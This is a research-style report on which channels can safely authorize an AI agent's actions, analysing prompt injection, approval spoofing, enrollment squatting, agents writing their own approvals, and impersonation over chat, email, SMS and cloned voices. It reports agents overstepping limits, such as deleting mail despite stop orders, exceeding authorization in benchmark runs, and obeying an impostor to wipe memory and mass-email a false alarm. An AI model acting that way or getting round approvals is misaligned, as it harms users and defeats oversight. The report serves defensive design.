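# Which communication channels should be allowed to authorize an AI agent's actions

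## Agents, approvals and the channels that carry them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and other programs carry it out, for example by sending an email, paying a bill, deleting a file or running a command. Many agents stop before a risky step and wait for a person to approve it. The channel is the path that carries the request to that person and the answer back. It may be the chat window where the person gives the agent its tasks, a Slack message, an email, a phone call, a tap on a notification or a signature from a separate device. Channels differ in who can read them, who can write to them and how much of the action they show. This report is about which channels should be allowed to authorize which actions.

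### From text to action

A language model on its own produces only text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how that text turns into action. The prompt lists the available tools and explains how to call them. The model then writes a tool call, which is a request to use a tool with specific parameters. For a payment, these include the payee, the account number and the amount. The system around the model, which holds the passwords and the program code, executes the call and can return the result to the model for its next step.

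*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unsanctioned agents on their computers, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. Its working definition of an agent is software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools such as a command line, a file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets this definition, and a script of a few dozen lines can too.

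Approval fits between a tool call and its execution, when the model has specified the action in full but nothing has happened yet. A gateway, meaning software outside the agent, can hold the call until a valid approval arrives.

### Why agents pause

Developers' guides mostly agree on when an agent should ask a person for approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must ask if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action costs more than the agent may spend alone. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent must ask before making an irreversible payment even if it is almost certain the payment will succeed.

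The simplest reason to require approvals is that agents make mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw quickly deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, although she had told it to confirm before acting (Fortune, 2026). In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Yue said her inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its context, or shorten the record of the conversation it was working from, and her instruction was lost. She typed several orders to stop, but the agent continued. Her safeguard was an instruction in the agent's context, and no separate program blocked the deletions.

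An agent can also complete its task correctly and then go beyond it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of such overreach. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing it, and which actions fall outside it. The test environment left the forbidden actions technically possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the model and the software around it, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference to it.

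Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. This is only mildly encouraging for approvals, because it is a correlation and the "user" was a near-scripted program. The program refused every out-of-bounds proposal put to it, but a tired person may approve some.

Users complain more often about agents that overstep than about agents that ask needlessly. Of the user reports analyzed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5 percent concern actions outside the intended scope, 4.2 percent concern consequential or hard-to-reverse steps that the agent took without asking, and 1.2 percent concern agents that asked needlessly. People are probably more likely to report a lost folder than an unnecessary prompt, so these figures may overstate the difference in how often the problems occur.

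The remaining reason is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads instead of doing what its user asked. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which an attacker who never talks to the agent plants the instruction in a web page, an email, a document or a tool's output and waits for the agent to fetch it during ordinary work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says models are vulnerable because they do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. It compares the model to a "confusable deputy", a helper with real authority whom an outsider can trick into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the view that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

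*INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6 percent across attacked runs, and newer models were not reliably safer. Success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks against any of the seven models tested. When the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times, success rose to about 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5 and at least 78 percent against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, the kind an approval would guard against, succeeded less often, at about 8 percent against Sonnet 5 and 29 percent against GPT-5.5.

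Whether a planted instruction works also depends on the channel. *LivePI* (2026) found that instructions planted in a group chat worked on every model tested, while the same approach by email worked in 2 to 20 percent of cases. An outsider may therefore be able to steer an agent through the same workplace chat that a manager uses to approve payments.

Injection makes approval harder because an agent under an attacker's control may write a request designed to get approved. When an agent has made an honest mistake, it will usually still describe the action as it understands it.

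### How common approvals are

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise agents as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Fifteen use runtime approval, meaning they pause during the work and leave a decision to a person. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may access, and 14 let them write rules.

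The figures rest on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so they may miss mechanisms that companies do not disclose. They also count how many products offer approval, not how many people use it. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI both have modes that skip approval prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026 and found approval prompts in four. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser and gave them no way to set permissions for that browser.

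Wang and colleagues classify runtime approvals by six features: what the person approves, how finely, what triggers the question, which answers are possible, how the product limits fatigue, and how much it shows. They do not include the channel that carries the question and answer.

### An invoice for 4,800 euros

A small company might use an agent to read incoming invoices and prepare payments. An invoice for 4,800 euros arrives from a supplier the company has paid for years. The name, logo and order number match, but the account number differs from the one on last quarter's invoice. The finance manager, who can approve payments, receives the request "Pay 4,800 euros to the supplier?", which doesn't include the change of account number.

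The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice and the agent copied his account number correctly. The agent may also have misread a digit on a genuine invoice, or followed invisible instructions in the file to substitute another account and conceal the change. The manager sees the same one-line request in every case and can release the money with one tap.

Showing her the full account number would help if she had the old one to compare it with, but she would learn only that the number had changed. To find out whether the supplier changed it, she would have to ask the supplier without using the phone number on the new invoice.

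### Identity, permission and understanding

"Please confirm" can mean several things, and systems often fail to distinguish them. Authentication establishes who is answering. Authorization means that someone entitled to decide has allowed this particular tool call to run. Confirming understanding establishes only that the agent and the person mean the same task.

Authentication, confirmation and authorization can each occur without the others. When the finance manager logs in with her password and a code from her phone, the system knows who she is, but she hasn't approved anything. When the agent writes "you want me to pay this invoice today, correct?" and gets a yes, it has confirmed that it understood the task, but anyone at that keyboard could have typed the yes, and the exchange didn't mention the account number. An intern's signature from the intern's own phone proves who signed and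 what they signed for, but it doesn't authorize the payment if interns aren't allowed to release payments.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, draw a related distinction between who is speaking, which calls are allowed, and whether the human approved exactly this effect. They cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. Someone who did not own the agent asked it for a destructive reset. The agent asked for confirmation twice, but the same person gave both confirmations in the same conversation, so they established only that the agent had understood the request, not that the owner wanted the reset.

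### Ten channels

Products already send approvals over many channels. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code pauses at a permission prompt in the terminal until the user responds, and an add-on can forward the prompt so that the user can answer from elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* also describes forwarding prompts to chat channels. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* lists nine messaging and email services that its workflow tool can use for approvals: n8n's own chat, Slack, Discord, Telegram, Microsoft Teams, Google Chat, WhatsApp, Gmail and Outlook. The approval may use a different channel from the task, so one person can chat with the agent while another approves in Slack.

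Banks and login systems have long used other means, and the comparison has to include them.

| Channel | How the request arrives | How the answer comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own chat or terminal | A question appears where the person gives the agent its tasks | The person types yes or presses a key |
| Workplace chat | A bot posts a message in Slack, Teams or a similar service | The approver presses a button or replies |
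| Email | A message describes the action | The approver replies or follows a link |
| Text message | A short message reaches the approver's phone number | The approver replies or follows a link |
| Voice or video call | A colleague or an automated caller states the request | The approver answers aloud or presses a key |
| One-time code | A server sends a short code, or an app or token generates one | The approver types the code into a page or chat |
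| Push approval | A notification appears on the approver's phone | The approver taps approve or deny; some versions also require a number from another screen |
| Passkey on a separate device | A page on the approver's phone shows the request | The approver unlocks the phone, and a cryptographic key on it signs a challenge from the server |
| Hardware token with its own screen | A small dedicated device displays details such as payee and amount | The approver presses a button, and the device signs or produces a code |
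| Two people approving separately | Two approvers each receive the request, on their own accounts and devices | The gateway runs the call only after both agree |

Some of these are used together. A one-time code proves possession of a phone or token but may not describe the action, in which case the approver has to learn about it some other way. Two-person approval relies on other channels, and its value depends on which ones the two people use. Courier, a company that sells notification software, collects answers through buttons in Slack, signed links in emails and text messages, and phone notifications that open a separate page. The phone notification only alerts the approver, so the security of the answer depends on the page.

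### Spoofing, coercion and inattention

An approval can go wrong even though the gateway receives a yes and does what its rules require.

Spoofing means that either the request for approval or the answer to it is false. The answer is false when an impostor uses the finance manager's Slack account to approve a payment, or when the agent itself produces the yes. The request is false when the manager really does answer, but the message shows the supplier's usual account while the tool call contains another. Two properties of a channel are directly relevant to this threat. Independence means that an attacker who controls the agent still cannot produce, read or answer the approval. Binding means that a yes is valid for one exact action, once.

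Coercion means that the real approver says yes because someone pressures or threatens her. A caller claiming to be the chief executive may insist that the supplier will halt deliveries within the hour, or someone may threaten her in person. She passes the identity check and the account number on the screen may be correct, so the gateway detects nothing unusual.

Inattention means that the real approver answers without considering the request. After releasing thirty invoices in a morning, she might approve the thirty-first because it looks like the rest, even though it clearly shows a new account number. An attacker can cause this by sending repeated requests until she gives in, as intruders have done with push approvals for logins, but it can also happen on an ordinary busy day.

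Research on agents covers spoofing far better than it covers the people who approve their actions. Kodathala and colleagues ran twelve kinds of attack on approval systems, but they used simulated approvers and language models in the manager's place and make no claim about how often people catch an attack. Much of the evidence on coercion and inattention has to come from older settings in which people approve logins and payments.

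## Whether the agent can reach the channel

An agent that can approve its own requests doesn't need to deceive a person into approving them. If the finance manager approves payments by typing "yes" in a chat that the agent can also write to, an attacker who controls the agent can type it for her. Kodathala and colleagues propose a criterion for independence that rules this out: an approval protects an action only if an attacker can't produce it by compromising the agent. They also require binding.

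The criterion comes from login security. A password and a code from a phone count as two factors because a thief who steals the password still lacks the code. But if the user types both into the same fake login page, the thief who runs the page gets both, so they count as only one factor against him.

### What the agent can reach

Applying the criterion requires knowing what an attacker gains by taking over an agent. Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker gains everything the agent controls: its memory and context, every tool it can call and every result it reads, every place where it can read or write (including its chat with the user), the computer it runs on, and any password or key on that computer. They trust only the gateway, which runs on a different computer, and the approver's phone with the key on it.

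An approval is not independent if this attacker can see or reconstruct a valid answer, compute one without the approver, or write to the channel that carries the answer back. Kodathala and colleagues call such an approval "single-factor with respect to the agent", however many codes and devices it involves.

Independence therefore depends on where a factor is located, and the same kind of factor can be independent in one company but not in another. Independence can also change over time. Suppose the manager approves payments by following a link in an email, and the agent has no access to her mail. If the company later connects the agent to her inbox so that it can collect invoices, the agent can open the link itself, even though the approval system hasn't changed.

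Passing the test is only a minimum. The manager can still approve a fraudulent payment on a phone that the agent cannot reach.

### Chats, codes, keys and tokens

A yes typed in the agent's chat fails this test, because the agent can write there and its own software determines what counts as a yes. Many developers start with a similar setup. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software kits that developers use to build and run agents. One had no approval step. In the other nine, they judged that the agent could reach the built-in approval step, generally because the code that requests approval runs in the same process as the agent. They inferred this from the designs rather than measuring it.

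A one-time code starts out better, since it reaches the manager's phone without passing through the agent. It stops being independent when she pastes it into the agent's chat, because the agent can then use it for a different tool call. If the secret that generates the codes is on the agent's computer, for example in a password manager the agent can open, the agent can generate codes without her. She could avoid pasting the code into the chat by typing it into a page that the gateway serves, but the code still wouldn't identify which payment she was approving.

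Kodathala and colleagues also do not count a passkey on the agent's own machine as independent. Hardware can solve part of this problem. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025), part of the login guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes keys that software can copy from keys that never leave a protected chip or a dedicated device. Software may still be able to get the chip to produce a signature, so NIST also describes authenticators that require a deliberate act each time, such as pressing a button, to make it harder for malware to use them without the owner's knowledge. An agent cannot press a physical button, but it may control the screen that tells the manager what she is pressing the button for.

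Passkeys that sync between devices are easier to misjudge. The manager may approve only on her phone, but if her passkey syncs to the laptop where the agent runs, that laptop also has a copy of the key.

A phone prompt whose text the agent wrote is a borderline case. The attacker cannot tap the button, but he can choose what the manager believes she is approving. Kodathala and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about this case. Their overview of designs lists only the display as deficient, while their formal analysis finds that the prompt also fails independence. It seems clearer to treat display and independence as separate problems, because moving the prompt to a different device would not correct the misleading text.

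In Slack, whether the agent can approve its own request depends on whose credentials it holds. If the agent has only its own bot account, it can post a request, and the gateway can accept answers only from the manager's account. If the agent holds a token that lets it post as the manager, it can write the approval itself, and the message will appear under her name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot make the model use or disclose them. But a model that has never seen the token can still call a tool that uses it, so the company also has to remove the agent's ability to post as the manager.

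### Who enrolls the approver's key

A passkey on a separate phone gives no protection if the phone belongs to the attacker. Before a gateway can check an approver's signatures, someone has to enroll her key, which means recording its public half next to her name. In the attack that Kodathala and colleagues call enrollment squatting, the agent enrolls its own key for a person who doesn't have one yet, and then approves its own requests. If the company names the finance manager as an approver on Friday and she plans to set up her phone on Monday, the agent can enroll a key in her name over the weekend, and every signature it then makes with that key will be valid.

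Kodathala and colleagues examined this with Tamarin, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. When they dropped the assumption that only the device's owner can enroll a person's first key, four guarantees stopped holding, including the guarantee that an action runs only if the approver approved it. Their gateway rejects a first key unless it comes with a one-time token, which the approver must receive by a route the agent can't reach.

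NIST has a rule for later keys that would stop many such attacks. Whoever adds a key must first log in at the highest security level the account supports or the level at which the new key will be used, whichever is lower. The service must also notify the account's owner by some means independent of the enrollment. But in an example quoted in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack* (Sakimura, 2025), an account that has only the lowest level of login needs only that level to gain a stronger key. If the manager's account has just a password and the password is on the agent's computer, the rule doesn't stop the agent from adding a key.

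An agent could also gain access to the channel when the user moves to a new phone. NIST lets a user link a new device with a single-use code that is valid for at most ten minutes, and forbids sending the code by email. It warns that an attacker may trick the user into handing over the code. A manager who asks her agent to help set up the new phone might give it the code voluntarily.

When a user loses a passkey, NIST allows services to send recovery codes to an email address or phone number that the user registered earlier. A user who has recovered an account can then enroll new keys. The requirements vary with the account's security level. An agent that reads the manager's mail may find it easier to claim a lost phone than to attack the passkey. NIST requires services to notify the owner after every recovery, but an agent that can delete mail could delete the notice. It helps that the service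 must also send a notice to a postal address if it has no electronic address other than the one that received the recovery code.

### NIST's definition of an out-of-band device

When an agent can reach a channel, the usual remedy is a second device. NIST defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user possesses and controls, and that the login service can address individually and communicate with securely over a channel independent of the login session. A phone that receives text messages, calls or requests in an app can qualify. NIST prohibits email for this purpose. It also restricts use of the telephone network, so an organization that relies on calls or texts has to assess and accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for a replacement.

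The definition allows both channels to end on the same device, provided that the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. A person can therefore log in to a website on a phone and confirm in an app on the same phone. The condition on leaks is much harder to meet when an agent runs on the device, because an agent that can read the screen or notifications can carry information between the channels without the user. The same problem arises when the agent runs on a laptop that mirrors the manager's text messages.

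NIST also requires a secret to pass between the two channels. The user either reads a code on the phone and types it into the login session, or reads it in the session and enters it on the phone. (NIST no longer accepts comparing two codes and tapping approve, because people worn down by repeated requests approved without comparing.) Both directions are acceptable for a person logging in. But when the session is a chat with an agent, typing the phone's code into the chat gives the agent a valid answer. Entering the chat's number on the phone avoids this, because an agent that knows the number still cannot submit it from the manager's phone.

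NIST wrote these rules for logins by people. They help identify weak channels, but an agent may still be able to reach a channel that complies with them.

### How CIBA sends a request to a second device

An existing standard describes how software can request an approval on someone's phone without handling her password or key. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, usually shortened to CIBA, had cases such as a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper approving a payment at a till in mind. The program that wants permission is the client. The identity service that knows the user is the provider. With an agent as the client, the invoice payment would go as follows:

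1. The agent sends a request straight to the provider. It proves its own identity and includes exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as the manager's email address. It may add a short message for her to see.
2. The provider checks the request and returns an identifier that is too long to guess, along with an expiry time. In the specification's example, the request expires after two minutes.
3. The provider contacts the manager's phone over its own connection. She authenticates there and approves or refuses.
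4. The agent learns the result in a way fixed when it registered with the provider. It either asks at intervals (five seconds unless the provider sets another), receives a signal to collect the result, or receives the result directly.
5. If she approved, the agent gets an access token, which it presents to the payment service. The identifier stops working once the agent has exchanged it for the token.

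The manager's answer goes from her phone to the provider without passing through the agent, so the third step is independent of the agent. In the first step, the agent chooses whom to ask, so the payment service has to check that the person who answered is allowed to release payments. The agent also supplies the message, which is meant to help the user match the two devices and may be just a short code.

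To stop strangers from sending prompts, a provider can optionally require a secret "user code", which the user gives to the client for each request. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the client to store the code, but a compromised agent can ignore this rule, so the protection can be weaker with an agent than with ordinary software.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA as one way to get a person's approval for an agent's action. In their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. It should turn the confirmation into a permission from an authorization server, which issues access tokens. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, but it is not a finished standard.

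They also acknowledge that CIBA is a poor fit for approvals in the middle of a task, because the client has to start the process. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a newer proposal in which the service that controls the money would start it instead, by issuing a signed challenge when a particular payment needs approval. The agent would pass the challenge to another program, which would take it to an authorization server. That server would ask the manager for approval and issue a token for this one transaction. The agent would still relay the challenge, but it would no longer decide when to ask, and the signature should expose any change it made to the challenge.

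### Nine designs on one gateway

Experiments can partly show whether any of this stops attacks. Kodathala and colleagues built nine approval designs as settings of one gateway, so the designs differ only in the protection each leaves out. Their reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), sends the approver's phone a description that the gateway generates from the tool call. A passkey on the phone signs the approval, and the gateway runs only the call it has stored.

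| Design | What the approver sees and does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing; the call runs if the rules allow it | All protections |
| Yes in chat | Answers a question in the agent's own channel | Independence |
| Agent-written summary | Approves the agent's text outside the chat | Trusted display |
| Approval of a run or session | Signs with a passkey, but not for a specific call | Binding |
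| One-time code | Supplies a code unrelated to the call | Binding; a record others can verify |
| Payee and amount only | Signs after seeing these two details | Display of the other details |
| Confirmation on the agent's computer | Confirms a trusted display, without a phone or signature | Independence if the computer is compromised; a record others can verify |
| ASU | Signs on the phone after seeing a trusted display | None of these |
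| ASU without the agent's explanation | The same, with the agent's own text removed | None of these |

The main experiment consists of 27,108 scripted trials. In each of 28 scenario variants, a fully compromised agent tries one technique, such as forging its description of an action or flooding the approver with requests. An attack counts as successful if the harmful action appears in a mock ledger, whatever the agent reports.

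Software simulated five kinds of approver: one compares every detail, one reads only the prominent fields, one is careless, one becomes less careful as requests accumulate, and one accepts the agent's text as true. The researchers chose the error rates themselves. For example, the careless approver approves 30 percent of requests without reading them, and the one that reads only prominent fields misses a changed name in an email address 20 percent of the time. The attacks' success rates therefore depend on these assumptions, except where a design makes an attack impossible.

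A further test replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In another, 15 language models from nine vendors acted as approvers and made 6,120 decisions. The researchers also analyzed several of the designs with Tamarin, which found ways around independence for the yes in chat, the one-time code relayed through the chat and the agent-written summary. It confirmed independence for ASU, assuming that the approver decides from the trusted display, that only she can enroll her first key, and that the page showing her the action is honest.

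The scripted attacker is weaker than a determined one because it uses one technique per scenario and doesn't switch when that technique fails. The researchers expect that an attacker who tried everything would do better, particularly against agent-written summaries, and might find attacks on ASU that the scripts don't include.

### What the second device added

Confirming actions on a second device added no measured protection. Confirmation on the agent's own computer did as well as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons in the scripted trials and in every comparison on AgentDojo. The three exceptions all came from a scenario about standing approvals, and they arose because only ASU offered an "allow similar" option, not because it used a phone.

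The experiment's design made this result almost inevitable. The attacker controlled the agent but never the display of the computer it ran on, so a trusted window on that computer was necessarily as safe as a phone. Kodathala and colleagues report the result as negative and give this explanation themselves. Developers can still learn from it that, as long as the agent can't control the display or the confirmation, a phone cannot make up for a missing trusted display or missing binding, and a company that has both gains little from the phone.

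Whether an agent can reach a confirmation window on the manager's laptop depends on what the agent controls. A prompt injection that only influences the model's text cannot press a key in a separate window. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on the laptop may be able to alter the program that shows the window, and one that operates the mouse and keyboard may be able to click "approve". Such agents can reach a confirmation on the laptop but not one on her phone. If the agent runs on a cloud server with no access to the laptop, the laptop is already a separate device.

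The phone is also useful when there is no attack, because its passkey produces a signature that a bank, an auditor or a court can verify with the public key, without trusting the company's records. The on-computer confirmation in the study produced no signature. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worthwhile when the agent's computer may be compromised or when someone will later have to prove the approval.

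Both arguments depend on the phone being safe, and the study excludes attacks on it. A company that installs the agent on the manager's phone, or lets it control the phone from her laptop, loses the separation between the agent and the phone. The study also did not test whether people read a request more carefully when it arrives on another device.

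## Who is really answering

Even a channel that the agent can't tamper with can carry an approval from the wrong person. If the finance manager approves payments in Slack, an approval may come from a thief who has her password, a colleague at her unlocked laptop, or a stranger using her name, if the software identifies approvers by name alone.

### A changed name on Discord

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each of the OpenClaw agents they attacked an email account, its own storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent's owner instructed it on Discord, but other people could message it there too, so the agent had to work out which sender was its owner.

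One researcher kept asking an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same Discord channel. Ash refused again because the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was still the researcher's. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and judged ownership by the name and tone. It complied with orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and reassign administrative access.

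A researcher later used the same method to tell Ash about a made-up emergency and ask it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole mailing list. Within minutes other participants were asking about the message, and by then it was too late to recall the emails, even if someone had exposed the impostor.

These single cases don't show how often such an attack works. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. Ash also ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and other models might do better. Still, the impostor's user ID was the same in both channels, and the agent relied on it in only one of them.

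Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so it is available in every channel. They add that this works on only one platform at a time and gets harder when an agent deals with its owner across several services. The model would also still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, a check it had already skipped once.

### Names that users can change

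Most chat services give each account at least two labels, including a display name and a permanent identifier. The display name is for people to read. Its holder can change it at will, and often two people can use the same one. The identifier is a number or string that the service assigns and the user cannot change, so software should use it to check whose approval counts.

Usernames can change owners. The holder of a Telegram handle such as @alice can give it up, and someone else can then register it. A company that still lists @alice as an approver could be authorizing a stranger.

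OpenClaw's developers made this mistake repeatedly. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories, or notices of vulnerabilities, that people filed against the software between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They looked closely at 35 advisories on the code that connects OpenClaw to 15 messaging services, including Slack, Teams, Telegram and WhatsApp:

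| Flaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| The code checked senders against the list of permitted people by a name that users can change | 13 |
| The code did not properly verify that a message came from the messaging service | 10 |
| The connection leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent | 12 |

The connection to Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, shows how the first flaw arose. If an operator listed "alice" as a permitted sender, the code accepted the account whose permanent identifier was "alice", but it also accepted any account with that display name. The developers allowed this deliberately because names are convenient, and their automated tests confirmed that matching by name worked. A similar test for Telegram checked that the software accepted group messages from listed usernames, but since the fix it checks that the software blocks them.

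The developers fixed this mostly by deleting the comparison of names, which required no new cryptography. For Telegram, they also supplied a tool that looks up each username on an operator's list and replaces it with the account's number, because the stricter check would otherwise have locked out authorized users. If a username has already passed to someone else, the tool presumably cannot detect this and would make the wrong person's access permanent.

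A permanent identifier is useful only if the message really came from the service. Chat services usually deliver messages to a program by sending them to its web address with a cryptographic code that the program can check. A program that skips the check may accept a forged message carrying any identifier. OpenClaw's documentation for its connection to Twilio, a telephone and text-message service, listed skipping the check as an option and described it only as "less secure".

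By mid-April, 119 of the 470 advisories concerned the messaging connections. One explanation Suwansathit and colleagues give is that developers wrote each connection separately, with no shared code for checking identity, and so repeated one another's errors. This fits better than their claim that the volume has a single recurring cause, the use of changeable names, because names account for only 13 of the 35 advisories they sorted.

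The advisories record flaws that people found in a very popular project, not attacks, and they don't show how common such flaws are elsewhere. Most concern who may give the agent instructions of any kind, not just approvals. But software that accepts an impostor's messages will generally accept his approvals too.

### Approvals in Slack and Teams

Workplace chat looks safer than Discord because the company issues the accounts. Products already rely on it for consequential decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how Salesforce connected Slack to OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, so that a team member can approve an agent's request for more permissions. Approval changes what the agent is allowed to access from then on, so an impostor who approves a request can affect more than one action.

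People share workspaces with apps, and an app may be able to act with someone else's authority. *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) examined how apps in Slack and Teams interact with users and with one another. It found that the platforms gave apps broader access than they needed and did not check every action against the app's permissions. In the paper's demonstrations, a malicious app could read messages it had no permission to read, start fake video calls and merge code into a company's repository without any user's approval.

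The merged code is the closest parallel to a forged approval. An app connected to a repository acts on commands that appear in the chat, so a second app that can issue those commands can use the first app's access. A gateway that waits for the word "approved" in a Slack channel is vulnerable in the same way. The AI agent is often an app in that workspace, along with the calendar, the survey tool and anything else the company has installed.

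The platforms have also had flaws in how they show who is speaking. In November 2025 the security company Check Point described several flaws in Teams, which Microsoft had fixed by then. An attacker could change a sent message without triggering the "edited" label, make a notification appear to come from someone else, and forge a caller's name. Before the fixes, an approver who relied on the name in a Teams notification could not have detected a forgery.

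A gateway can avoid much of this by ignoring typed text. It can post a button in Slack, verify that Slack sent the report of a press, and check that the permanent identifier of the account that pressed it matches the approver's. This shows which account answered, but not whether the manager was the one using it. To confirm that, the gateway has to require something more, such as a fresh login or her passkey, and the approval then comes through a channel other than Slack.

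### Email and text messages

The name in an email's "From" line also does not verify who sent the message, because the sender's software can put any name there. Standards such as DMARC let the receiving server check that a message came from a system authorized by the owner of the sending domain, which stops many crude forgeries. They do not stop messages from a domain that differs from the real one by a letter, or messages that an intruder sends from the manager's own mailbox.

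NIST's reasons for banning email as an out-of-band channel are similar. Someone may be able to open a mailbox with only a password, and others can intercept or reroute messages on the way. Approval links have a further weakness, because they work for anyone who opens them, including a colleague to whom the manager forwarded the email. If the link leads to a page where the manager must sign in with a passkey, the email only delivers the request, and a thief who reads it cannot approve anything.

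A text message goes to whichever phone the carrier has linked to the number. In number hijacking, often called SIM swapping, an attacker persuades the carrier to move the approver's number to his phone. He can then receive and answer her texts and calls, while her phone loses its connection. For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American carriers and asked to move the numbers. All five used identity checks that an attacker could get around. Carriers have had years to improve since then, so the study is better evidence of how the weakness works than of how widespread it is now.

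In January 2024, someone took over the phone number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X, reset the password and falsely announced that the commission had approved a group of bitcoin funds. The commission did approve them the next day, but the announcement had already moved the market.

NIST tells services to check for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card or carrier, before they rely on a phone number. A company whose gateway accepts "reply YES to approve" would need access to this information, which many small companies don't have. Text messages work better for alerts than for approvals. If the manager gets a text about a payment she never approved, she can object, and an attacker would have to hijack her number just to keep the alert from her.

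### Voices and faces

People tend to trust a voice more than a text, and a face more than a voice. In early 2024, this trust cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the financial officer and several colleagues, the employee made 15 transfers.

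The employee was genuine and able to make the payment, but the person who authorized it was an impostor. The video call made things worse by overcoming the correct suspicion that the written message had raised. A company that treats a call as stronger confirmation than an email would have made the same mistake.

Experiments suggest the employee was not unusually gullible. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners recordings of real and cloned voices. The listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, they identified clones correctly only about 60 percent of the time. They did not know the speakers personally, so someone who has worked with the finance manager for ten years may do better. But the listeners were trying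 to spot fakes, which people on a busy afternoon usually are not, and cloning has probably improved since.

An automated call that asks the approver to press 1 doesn't depend on recognizing her voice, but it proves only that someone answered the phone. Adding a spoken PIN helps until she says it to a fake caller or where an agent that takes notes in her meetings can hear it.

### Calling back

The usual defense against a caller impersonating someone is to hang up and call that person on a number recorded earlier. This works because many more people can place a call under someone's name than can receive calls at that person's number. The Arup fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office. Checking before the transfers would have prevented the loss.

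The phone number has to come from a record that neither the impostor nor the agent can change. This condition is easy to miss with an agent that handles invoices, because its job naturally includes updating suppliers' contact details. A number added last week with an invoice is no more trustworthy than that invoice. If an instruction hidden in the invoice makes the agent replace both the account number and the phone number, the finance manager will call the fraudster, who will confirm the new account.

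If the agent calls the supplier, the manager has only the agent's word that all is well. If she calls herself, a hijacked number or diverted line could connect her to the attacker, and she would again have to judge whether the voice is genuine. A call-back also takes several minutes of two people's time, so companies can realistically require it only for rare actions, such as the first payment to a new account.

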